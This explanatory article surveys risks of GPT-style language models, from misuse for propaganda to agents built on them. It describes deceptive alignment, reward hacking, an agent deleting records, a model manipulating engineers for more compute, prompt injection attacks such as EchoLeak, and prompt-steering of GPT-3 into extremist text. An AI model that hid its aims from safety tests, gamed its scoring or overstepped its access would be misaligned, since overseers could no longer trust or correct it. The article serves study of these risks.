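# Two dangers of GPT-style language models: malicious use of their text, and more dangerous systems built from them

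## How a text generator works, and the two dangers seen in it

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. The best-known family is the GPT series from the American company OpenAI. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the type of neural network these models use. People use language models to draft letters, answer questions and write computer code. The models raise two main safety concerns. The first is that people can use the text to deceive and defraud. The second is that people can use a model as the starting point for a system that takes actions, and such a system may do harm that a text generator could not. A commenter on an online forum named both concerns in 2020, when GPT-3 was new.

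Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the models work, and of what developers add to a model to make it act.

### Predicting the next word

The model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023) illustrates this with the prompt "The best thing about AI is its ability to". One could scan billions of pages for that phrase and count how often each word follows it. In Wolfram's account, the model does something similar, but instead of relying on the literal phrase, it works from text that in some sense matches in meaning.

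Suppose only three words can come next, and the model gives "learn" a probability of 50 percent, "help" 30 percent and "surprise" 20 percent. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.5 selects "learn", a draw from 0.5 to 0.8 selects "help", and anything higher selects "surprise". If the draw is 0.62, the program adds "help" to the prompt, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, in which "people" might now rank high. The program writes a long essay by repeating this step a thousand times or more. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a different text on each run.

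Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 openings of the form "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more probable for 83 percent of the occupations. Adding "competent" before the occupation widened the gap. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio fell from −1.11 to −2.14, which (if the logarithm is natural) means that male words went from about three times as probable as female words to more than eight times. Adding "incompetent" barely changed the average, which was −1.15. The bias came from the training text, not from a rule written by OpenAI.

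People also use the prompt to give a model tasks. Brown and colleagues got GPT-3 to translate, do arithmetic and answer questions by writing an instruction into the prompt, often with 10 to 100 solved examples, and letting the model continue. The model's 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, did not change. People can therefore use the same model for any task they can phrase as the opening of a text, and those who trained it do not get to choose the tasks.

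### From predictor to agent

In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. The resulting predictor is called the base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

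Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples to change what a model does. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model on many helpful replies to questions. The philosopher Seth Lazar explains in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) that the model then predicts the most helpful continuation rather than just the most likely one. He adds that a model that is only helpful would also help someone who asks how to build a bomb.

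Reinforcement learning (RL) makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. In one common form, human raters compare pairs of replies, and a second program learns from their choices to predict how a rater would judge a new reply. Developers then train the model to write replies that this program rates highly. They use this method to make models less likely to give out dangerous information. They also use automatic scores where a machine can check the result, as in mathematics and code.

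A scaffold is an ordinary program that carries out the actions a model writes and feeds the results back to it. For example, when the model writes a request to multiply two numbers, the scaffold recognises the request, runs a calculator and inserts the answer into the text, and the model continues from there. The same procedure works with a web browser or a command line.

The resulting system is called an agent when it uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The definition in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds that people intervene relatively little while it runs. Brown and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. They listed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among the promising next steps.

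The model inside an agent still only generates tokens. But the agent passes them to a program that executes them, whereas a chatbot shows them to a person, who can doubt, check or ignore them.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of prompt injection on chatbots and agents. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will later process. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent run unauthorised code, leak data or take steps that nobody can reverse. The paper cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. A specially crafted email could have exposed sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything.

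Qi and colleagues also point out that an agent's errors can accumulate. Its plans, tool calls and stored notes each feed the next step, so a small early error can grow into a large one, often with no person watching while it is still easy to fix. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the damage then depends on how critical the connected systems are, what resources the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot with no access to a cloud server cannot start copies of itself there, whatever text it generates.

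Human feedback suits training a model to write text because the raters judge the text itself. An agent also acts in the world, and Lazar sees no guarantee that human feedback works equally well when what the raters judge differs from what the agent does. Scoring results directly, for example by whether a program passes its tests, partly solves this problem. But a system can then earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

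An AI system can learn unintended behaviour even when its training is scored accurately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The training scores had not revealed this behaviour.

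### Two concerns, four kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model. For example, a fraudster might have a model write a thousand messages, each in the style of the recipient's own bank, asking for a password. This is phishing, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists as misuse along with personalised propaganda and scams. Brown and colleagues argued that a model removes a limit on many such activities, which had depended on finding people who could write well enough. Models do seem to write well enough. In a study of 8,221 people, tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, machine-written political propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, against 23 points for real covert propaganda. However, the researchers gave participants the text to read, whereas real propagandists must first find readers.

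Starting-point risk is the risk that people turn a language model into a system that behaves more dangerously, whether or not they intend harm. Suppose a company gives a model access to a command line and tells it to free up space on a full server, and the resulting agent deletes the customer records. A text generator could at worst have recommended the deletion, and an employee could have refused.

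This risk is attributed to the original model, even though the harm comes from something people built later, because having the model lets them skip pretraining, the expensive part. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of a stronger one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lazar notes that researchers have also found it easy to remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning, even in GPT-4, one of the most capable models when he wrote. Developers who release a model therefore have to consider what other people could build from it, as well as what it does when released.

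Misuse and starting-point risk answer different questions. Misuse means that a person intended the harm, while starting-point risk concerns what people have built, whatever their motives. Asking the two questions separately about a case gives four kinds of harm.

| | Harm done by text that people read | Harm done by actions the system takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | Propaganda, phishing, scams | An attack that a person orders and an agent carries out |
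| **Nobody intends the harm** | False or dangerous advice | A break-in that an agent carries out without orders |

Misuse takes up the top row and starting-point risk the right-hand column, so the top right cell contains both. If a spy tells an agent to break into a company's network and it does, that is misuse because the spy intended the break-in. It is also starting-point risk because the text generator could not have entered the network until somebody gave it tools and a scaffold. The supplier can therefore stop such an attack by refusing the customer, or somebody can stop it by limiting what the agent can reach.

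Published schemes of AI risk mostly sort by the table's rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs, which fall outside the table), and warns that a risk may belong to more than one category. Its malfunctions include both a chatbot's invented facts and an agent's damaging actions. OpenAI likewise lists human misuse alongside "misaligned AI", meaning systems whose behaviour departs from people's values, instructions or intentions. It includes both influence on people and actions taken on their behalf in the second category. These schemes suit a reader who wants to know who is to blame. They are less useful for seeing what changed when developers began to connect text generators to tools, which the table's columns show.

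In borderline cases, the choice of column depends on whether the harm passes through a human reader. If a chatbot writes a malicious program and a criminal reads it and runs it, the case belongs in the left column because the system itself has taken no action. A model that somebody has fine-tuned to write better propaganda also belongs there, since it is more dangerous but still only generates text. An agent that opens accounts and posts propaganda unaided fits partly in both columns, because it takes actions but the harm comes when people believe what they read.

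The rows separate cases by whether someone intended the harm, not just the task. A developer who tells an agent to score well on a test has not ordered the break-in that the agent carries out along the way. The person who intends the harm does not have to be the user. If a thief had exploited EchoLeak, the case would have gone in the top row, even though the assistant's owner wanted only a summary of the morning's mail. The bottom right cell includes damage an agent does through a plain mistake as well as through misalignment, the pursuit of something other than what developers or users intended.

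The remaining cell, at the bottom left, is harmful text that nobody intended. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of the medical questions put to them. Lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a model had made up, and a chatbot has described a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. This kind of harm belongs to neither concern, because it is unintended and requires only a chatbot, so it can be set aside here. Inside an agent, however, a false statement that would have misled a reader can become the basis for the next action.

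Each of the following cases, from 2019 to 2026, goes in this table. Some are tests rather than real attacks, and each test goes in the cell for the harm its designers were looking for.

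## GPT-2 and GPT-3: holding back a model for fear of machine-written propaganda

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. The following year, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let outsiders use it only through an interface. The harm OpenAI feared belongs in the top left cell of the table because it is intended and done by text.

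Far more capable systems have replaced GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the test results below describe only the models of 2019 to 2021. The reasoning behind OpenAI's decisions remains more relevant than those results.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible malicious uses of the model: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a small version of the model and withheld the large one, the training data and the training code.

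The full model's writing was erratic. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit. It did poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted it was not sure this was right. OpenAI also knew that other groups could reproduce the model, so withholding it could only gain time.

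People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Many AI researchers objected that they could no longer check OpenAI's work. Some thought OpenAI was after publicity. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* lists François Chollet, founder of the software library Keras, among the critics who called the move a scaremongering stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) describes the theory that reporters would give more coverage to a dangerous-sounding model, and that the coverage would make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable.

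OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-2, which fits the charge, but a laboratory that sincerely wanted to warn the public would have done the same. The charge is also about OpenAI's motive, and it leaves open whether the model was dangerous.

The online magazine The Gradient published both sides of that question. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compares GPT-2 with the image editor Photoshop. It argues that edited photographs would have been powerful propaganda when people trusted photographs, but people learned to doubt them and would learn to doubt text too. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* counters that fake media has never been so easy to make, and that people have never relied so much on social media for the truth. The two articles disagree partly about whether the public can learn to doubt fakes faster than forgers can make them.

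In May 2019, OpenAI settled on a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. This was meant to give people time to adapt, but that time was limited because other groups could build the model themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing his copy, while students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

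| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

### The evidence behind the final release

The scores in the table come from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, published with OpenAI's own findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In an earlier test, 72 percent of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles. But a person had picked out the GPT-2 articles, so Kreps and McCain now tested the models without that help, as they would be used in a large spam or disinformation campaign.

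OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10. The full model's score of 6.91 corresponds to an average of almost 3 out of 4 per question.

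OpenAI said the scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the gain over the 774-million-parameter model seemed low. Propagandists could already use the smaller model, which was public, so the question was how much more convincing the full model would make their propaganda. The full model scored 0.19 points higher, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 200 readers per model. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If nothing comparable had been public, the full model's score of 6.91 would have been a reason for caution.

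The argument is weaker when a developer applies it to a series of its own releases. The developer can approve a large increase in small steps by comparing each model only with the previous one. The score rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million-parameter model and the full one, and most of that rise came with the August model, which had been public for two months when Kreps and McCain reported these scores.

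A propagandist can also choose the best stories, so average ratings matter less. Nineteen readers gave the full model's story top marks on all three questions, while 14 did so for the next smaller model's. Many readers noticed errors but still found the story credible because the events seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it.

A second group of researchers, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own purposes. They fine-tuned four versions of the model, one each on white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They had each version complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and used the last sentence of each result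 as the next prompt.

The researchers looked for words that set each version's output apart and had a program sort the texts by topic. The output fell into groups that matched the four ideologies. The versions sometimes lapsed. The white supremacist one, for example, once attacked Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. The researchers suspected that it had picked this up from a manifesto that sets out arguments against Christianity in order to refute them. The study showed that fine-tuning could reproduce an ideology's vocabulary and positions, but it did not test whether the results would persuade anyone.

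OpenAI also built a detector, which identified the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. Because people write most of the text on a website, a detector with that accuracy can still flag more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts, of which a machine wrote 100, and the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It catches 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. At 99.9 percent, the detector would wrongly flag about ten of the site's posts.

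A propagandist can also make detection harder. An earlier, simpler OpenAI detector recognised 93 percent of the full model's output when the model drew each token from the 40 most probable ones. When the model drew from its whole vocabulary, accuracy fell to 74 percent. The Middlebury researchers found that fine-tuning also helped to hide the text, as a detector called GROVER missed most of what their fine-tuned models wrote. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

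OpenAI's last argument for release was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". How much this proves depends on how well OpenAI could detect misuse, and its ability to do so improved considerably with GPT-3.

### GPT-3: better text, tighter access

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the full GPT-2. Before giving outsiders access, OpenAI's researchers tested whether readers could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had the model write an article of about 200 words for each. About 80 Americans then judged whether a person or a machine had written the articles they saw.

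Readers judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 86 percent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, 76 percent about those from the smallest version of GPT-3, and 52 percent about those from the full version. Guessing would have been right half the time. Accuracy was also 52 percent in a test with articles of about 500 words. Readers could no longer reliably recognize machine writing by its style, at least in short news items. But these results don't show whether readers believed the articles, since a reader can think a person wrote something and still doubt it.

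OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers instead of publishing it. From June 2020, it let selected developers and researchers send prompts to the model through an application programming interface (API), which returned the generated text. OpenAI could therefore review what customers planned to do, limit how much text they generated and cut them off. It had given up this control over GPT-2 by publishing it, and gave it up again years later with its gpt-oss models.

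### Testing GPT-3 as a propagandist

Two of the Middlebury researchers repeated their work with GPT-3. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found that a propagandist no longer needed fine-tuning, because a few examples in the prompt were enough. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist manifestos had taken them 10 to 12 hours, and the resulting model wrote everything in the style of a manifesto.

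McGuffie and Newhouse demonstrated this with questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built on the messages of an anonymous poster. When they asked whether the poster was a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence for it. They then put three questions into the prompt, each with the answer a believer would give. When they asked about the poster again, GPT-3 answered yes. With other examples in the prompt, it wrote antisemitic comments in Russian and threads in the style of a neo-Nazi forum, with several users replying to one another.

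McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt, so the samples were not rare successes. They thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about a copy of GPT-3 without them. Their study, like the GPT-2 study, measured what the model could write. They recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe it.

For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), CSET surveyed people and tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. In some of the tasks, a person wrote the prompts and selected from the output, an arrangement CSET called a human-machine team.

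| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very well, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Well, and consistently after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonably well, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the manner of QAnon | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
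| Wedging | Messages that set social groups against one another | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views on a policy | Changed survey answers, with human help |

The persuasion test covered American withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. After participants read five short messages against sanctions, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. GPT-3 wrote the messages but people selected them, so the result shows what a propagandist could do with the model rather than what the model could do alone.

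GPT-3 was weaker at writing longer texts. When the researchers gave it headlines and asked for articles in the style of particular newspapers, only 52 percent of its New York Times imitations matched the paper's style. Drew Lohn, a CSET co-author of the study, cautioned that the researchers had judged the match with their own classifier. Fine-tuning raised the scores considerably, but the researchers had to use GPT-2 for that part. They also found that extreme headlines gave them more control over the articles than neutral headlines, which produced more varied and less consistent results.

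The model was therefore most useful for the cruder kinds of propaganda. CSET said its main faults, a wandering narrative and a tendency towards extreme views, matter less in disinformation than elsewhere. Even so, Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion that no existing system could fully replace the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 American election. CSET considered its results a low-end estimate, since a government would have more resources and fewer scruples. It did not claim to know whether any government would use such a system.

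### Why nobody had seen the propaganda

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues report that some users discussed misusing the model after the February announcement, but they showed little technical understanding and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. OpenAI found no one sharing malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse.

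A search that finds no misuse is good evidence that there is none only if it would probably have found any that existed. Suppose forum monitors would notice nine in ten amateur spam projects. If they find none, there are probably few or none. But if they would notice only one in a hundred state operations, they learn almost nothing from finding none. OpenAI's researchers accepted this and concluded only that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

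OpenAI's caution limited the evidence further. Until November 2019, the public could download only the smaller versions of GPT-2, so nine months without visible misuse showed little about what people would do with the full model.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers also consulted professional analysts who track state-sponsored groups. The analysts had seen no discernible change in those groups' operations since the release of GPT-2. They explained that language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models produced better propaganda than existing methods, and techniques for controlling what they wrote were at an early stage. This explanation is more informative than the lack of sightings because it implies that the groups would start using the models once they produced better propaganda and were easier to control.

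OpenAI's researchers illustrated the problem of reliability with a social media bot that writes coherently 99 percent of the time. If it writes 10,000 posts, about 100 will be nonsense, and somebody has to read all 10,000 to find them. The bot saves people from writing the posts, but the need to check them still limits the size of the campaign. A model reliable enough to post unchecked would remove that limit, even if its best posts were no better. The researchers expected developers to eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users.

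CSET's results suggest that the limit was already lower for some kinds of text. A garbled paragraph can discredit a fake news article, but it does little harm to a conspiracy post that is already cryptic. GPT-3 also needed little human help to write short messages on a theme, and McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that three examples could steer it. On this evidence, short posts were a more immediate danger than long forged articles.

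After watching its customers, OpenAI similarly came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content could be a greater risk than long articles. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) had written long articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the cap made little difference to how often users broke the rules.

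By then OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. GPT-3 was better and more convenient than GPT-2, so the two counts are not directly comparable. But OpenAI could also now see what users did with the model, whereas with GPT-2 it had mainly seen what people said in public. That may partly explain why it had seen less misuse of GPT-2.

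Large propaganda campaigns using language models were still a forecast in 2023. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published that year and drawing on a workshop with 30 experts, calls the attempt to assess how language models might change propaganda campaigns "inherently speculative". Documented cases of people using ChatGPT for covert influence campaigns and scams appeared from 2024 onward.

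## The 2020 argument over whether GPT-3 is dangerous in itself

OpenAI worried about what people would do with the text GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced. In 2020, members of an online forum argued over whether a later model of the same kind could become dangerous even if nobody misused it or built anything from it. They called this hypothetical model GPT-N, meaning a much larger version of GPT-3 trained on much more text.

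The discussion began with an outsider who was puzzled by what people working on AI safety wrote about an AI's goals, its ability to deceive and its attempts to talk its way out of a sealed computer. The outsider saw none of this in GPT-3, which predicted text. One reply was that GPT-3 was far too stupid for such things, and that safety research exists to prepare for smarter systems. A commenter then took up the outsider's doubt.

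### The graphing calculator

The commenter started from a simple view of GPT-3 as a program that produces text nobody would be surprised to find on the internet. A larger model would produce even less surprising text. On this view, safety concerns about GPT-N "mostly have to do with misuse", or with people using it as a starting point for systems with more dangerous behaviour.

To explain the doubt, the commenter made up a deliberately silly argument about graphing calculators:

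1. A graphing calculator has a goal, which is to multiply numbers.
2. A clever enough calculator would recognise that killing its owner would help it achieve this goal.
3. Today's calculators are safe only because they are too stupid to recognise this.
4. Manufacturers keep improving calculators without working out how to align their goals with ours.
5. Therefore, a future calculator will probably kill its owner.

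Nobody accepts the conclusion, so something must be wrong with the premises. The commenter suspected that the problem lay in the words "goals" and "stupidity". A calculator multiplies because engineers built it to, and if a key sticks, it does not look for another way to get the answer. A better calculator has more functions and a sharper screen, but it is no closer to wanting anything. If the first premise is false, the rest of the argument fails.

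The commenter thought some arguments about GPT-3 might contain the same mistake in a less obvious form. The analogy shows that improvement alone is no reason to expect a machine to turn on its owner, though it does not show that GPT-N would be safe. Anyone who expects GPT-N to turn on its owner must also explain why it would have goals. The commenter knew of two such explanations, one about "inner optimizers" and one about the "universal prior", but admitted not understanding them well.

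### What training leaves open

Another forum member, the respondent, thought the worry reasonable but saw a difference between GPT-3 and a calculator. Engineers programmed every calculation that a calculator performs and know how the next model will differ, but nobody programmed GPT-3's calculations. OpenAI chose the network's layout and a training procedure that rewarded correct predictions. The procedure checks only the output, so it will keep any internal method that predicts well, whether that is a store of common phrases or something closer to thought.

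A program that knows common sequences of chess moves, for example, can predict the opening of a game, because thousands of games begin alike. By the fortieth move the position is probably new, and the program will predict well only if it keeps track of the pieces. A program that does this has a small world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes. The respondent was fairly confident that GPT-N would eventually have a very good model of the whole world, but "rather uncertain" that it would have goals.

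Having a model of the world does not give a program goals. To predict chess games, a program has to anticipate good moves for both White and Black, and blunders if the players are beginners. A goal of making either side win would not improve its predictions.

GPT-3 had already surprised people by writing a working app from a short description, although nobody had designed it to write apps. This supports the respondent's point that a network's design does not reveal what it has learned. But the ability to write an app on request is not much evidence either way about whether the model has goals.

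The 2020 post *Developmental Stages of GPTs* treats targeted misinformation as a lesser concern than models' growing ability to plan. This seems to reverse the commenter's priorities, but the two views partly overlap. A model that plans well is both more useful to a fraudster and a better starting point for an agent, and the commenter had allowed for both dangers. They disagree mainly about whether a model would ever plan toward a goal of its own.

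If it did and could only generate text, the harm would go in the bottom left cell of the table, which covers harm that nobody intends from text that people read. The examples there so far, such as invented legal precedents, are mistakes. A model with a goal could instead produce text for its effect on the reader. For example, it might keep advising engineers to give it access to more computers.

### Inner optimizers

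An optimizer searches among options for the one that scores best. Training is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that make a network's predictions more accurate. People who worry about inner optimizers think training might produce a network that runs its own search for something other than accurate predictions.

One participant in the 2020 discussion compared this with breeding hens. A farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs may also be selecting for aggression, and end up with hens that kill their cage-mates.

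The argument for language models starts from the fact that any network has limited storage and can do only limited computation for each token, so it predicts better if it uses both well. Fixed rules of thumb might be enough for familiar text, but a network could handle unfamiliar text better by comparing the likely results of different choices, such as which line of thought to follow. Training would then strengthen whatever part of the network makes these comparisons.

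That part of the network now works towards some goal, but training only selects for good predictions. Suppose one network aims to predict the next token, and another aims to spread copies of itself. If the second can work out that developers discard bad predictors, it will predict as well as the first during training and get the same score. It can pursue its real aim later, when people rely on it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Safety tests might not reveal it, because the network would have the same reason to do well on them.

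Sceptics object that GPT-3 learned from a fixed body of text. Its predictions did not change that text, so it could never improve its score by influencing anyone. Its parameters also stay the same while people use it, so it cannot learn from their reactions. These facts rule out the most direct way for a model to learn manipulation, but they leave open the possibility that a model acquires a goal because the goal helps it predict, and then manipulates people to achieve it.

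A search can also be narrow. A chess engine compares the consequences of legal moves but never looks for a way to distract its opponent. A network could similarly search for the best way to use its own memory without having any preference about the outside world. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the search would widen.

Some critics distrust the argument that a system will become a powerful optimizer because that would make it better at its job. The same argument could be made about almost any system. Such a design would be an advantage, but training changes a network in small steps and may never find it.

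A researcher who takes the danger seriously later acknowledged that nobody had seen a worrying example of it in a language model, though he expected examples in large enough models. He considered this danger more speculative than the danger from models that people deliberately train to achieve goals. The coin-collecting agent is not an example, because its developers had trained it to act rather than to predict text.

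### The universal prior

The other argument is about how a predictor chooses between theories that fit the evidence equally well. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "add two", but it also fits "add two until the hundredth number, then subtract". A predictor has to favour some theories before it sees any evidence, and the probabilities it starts with are called its prior. The respondent thought GPT-N would be catastrophic if its prior were anything like the universal prior. The respondent added that GPT-N's prior was probably not like that, but that the same worries might apply.

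The universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, is a mathematical ideal that favours short computer programs. A program that is *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string of symbols *x* is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it:

P(x) ∝ Σ 2^(−length of p), for all programs p that print x

Suppose a predictor has seen 0101. If the programs that print 01010 have a total weight of 0.006, and those that print 01011 have a total weight of 0.002, the predictor gives a 75 percent chance that the next symbol is 0. The programs' running time doesn't affect this probability.

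The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", meaning that intelligent beings inside some of its programs could manipulate its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning. It would take far longer to run but might be shorter, since the universe may have had a simpler beginning than the person's surroundings. A third could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe has simpler laws, the third program might be the shortest.

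Xu compares this with an imaginary programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program would be to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add one command to run it. Any safety features of the new language would be useless because almost every program would bypass them.

A universe with simple laws might produce intelligent beings. A story in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* imagines our descendants as such beings. They spread through the universe and discover that its laws are extremely simple to write as a program. They could then infer that anyone who uses the universal prior gives weight to that program, and so to what happens in our universe.

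In Xu's account, such beings would look for someone in another universe who uses the prior to make an important decision. They would simulate that person's world and put correct predictions wherever a simple program would read its output. The program would keep its influence as long as its predictions came true. When the person came to make the decision, the beings would change the output to suit themselves. If the person was deciding which computer program to run next, for example, they might get the person to run one that served the beings.

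One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains no instruction to cheat, because the beings' decision to cheat follows from the laws of their universe. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that the simplest universe might have most of the influence, because a program's weight falls so steeply as its length increases.

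The argument also depends on how many bits each program needs. Xu guesses that 16 bytes (128 bits) might be enough to specify a simple universe with intelligent life and the place to read its output. Those bits would divide the program's weight by 2¹²⁸ relative to a rival that did not need them. But the rival must specify where in our universe to find the person making the decision. The beings' program can leave this location out, because the beings find the person by looking for important decisions. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), reduces the dispute largely to this comparison, and he is unsure which side needs more bits.

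Wyeth no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed, but he notes that it requires intelligent life in the other universe to evolve fairly quickly, care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power to spare. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The beings could not simulate anyone using it, so they could not work out how to influence that person. People could use an approximation, but a practical one would favour programs that give quick answers, and a program that simulates whole universes is very slow.

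A reply to nostalgebraist compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government, who doesn't need to build a copy of the government to guess how officials will decide whom to trust. The reply also defends using an idealised predictor, since theorists often study a simple ideal and then correct for its differences from reality. nostalgebraist answers that a small difference can completely change the result. For example, engineers who ignore the very thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing will be wrong about how the air affects the wing.

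The objection about speed is especially strong for GPT-3, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers and so can't run a program that simulates a universe from beginning to end. A reader who reviewed Xu's essay argues that the danger does not depend on running such simulations, because a powerful AI could infer that it was probably in a simulation and then try to please whoever was running it. But the AI would have to estimate what civilisations in other universes would want, and GPT-3 was far from able to do that.

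Training a real neural network also favours some theories over others. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano calls this preference, the network's implicit prior, "wrong" because it makes networks generalise in ways people do not endorse. A network could fit all of its training text and still go wrong on new text, even without the influence of beings in other universes. This is a reason to test a model on unfamiliar text, but it does not show that the model has goals.

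### The model as a simulator of characters

*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous janus, offered another way to think about goals in a language model by distinguishing the model from the characters that appear in its text. If the prompt is the opening of a con man's letter, the model continues as the con man would. The con man's goal is to get the reader's money, but the model will just as readily write the reply of a suspicious bank clerk.

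On this view, the danger depends on which character a prompt produces. A fraudster who asks for a con man is misusing the model. But a user who jokes about hostile robots might get one without wanting it, because stories that begin with such jokes often go on to include hostile robots. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines a less obvious case, in which researchers ask a very capable model to predict a scientific paper from 2040. If AI systems are likely to write most papers by then, the model may predict what such a system would write, and that system might be dangerous.

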